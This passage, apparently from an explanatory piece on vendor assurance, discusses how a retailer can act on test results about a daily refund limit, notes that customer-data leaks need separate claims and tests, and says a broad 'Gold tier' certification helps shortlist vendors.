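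The retailer can act on the last two results. If 2,000 euros a day is too much, it can ask for a lower limit and accept that its staff will approve more refunds by hand. Neither result covers leaks of customer data, which would need a separate claim and tests. The Gold tier covers many subjects superficially, so the retailer might still use it to decide which three of thirty vendors to examine this closely.
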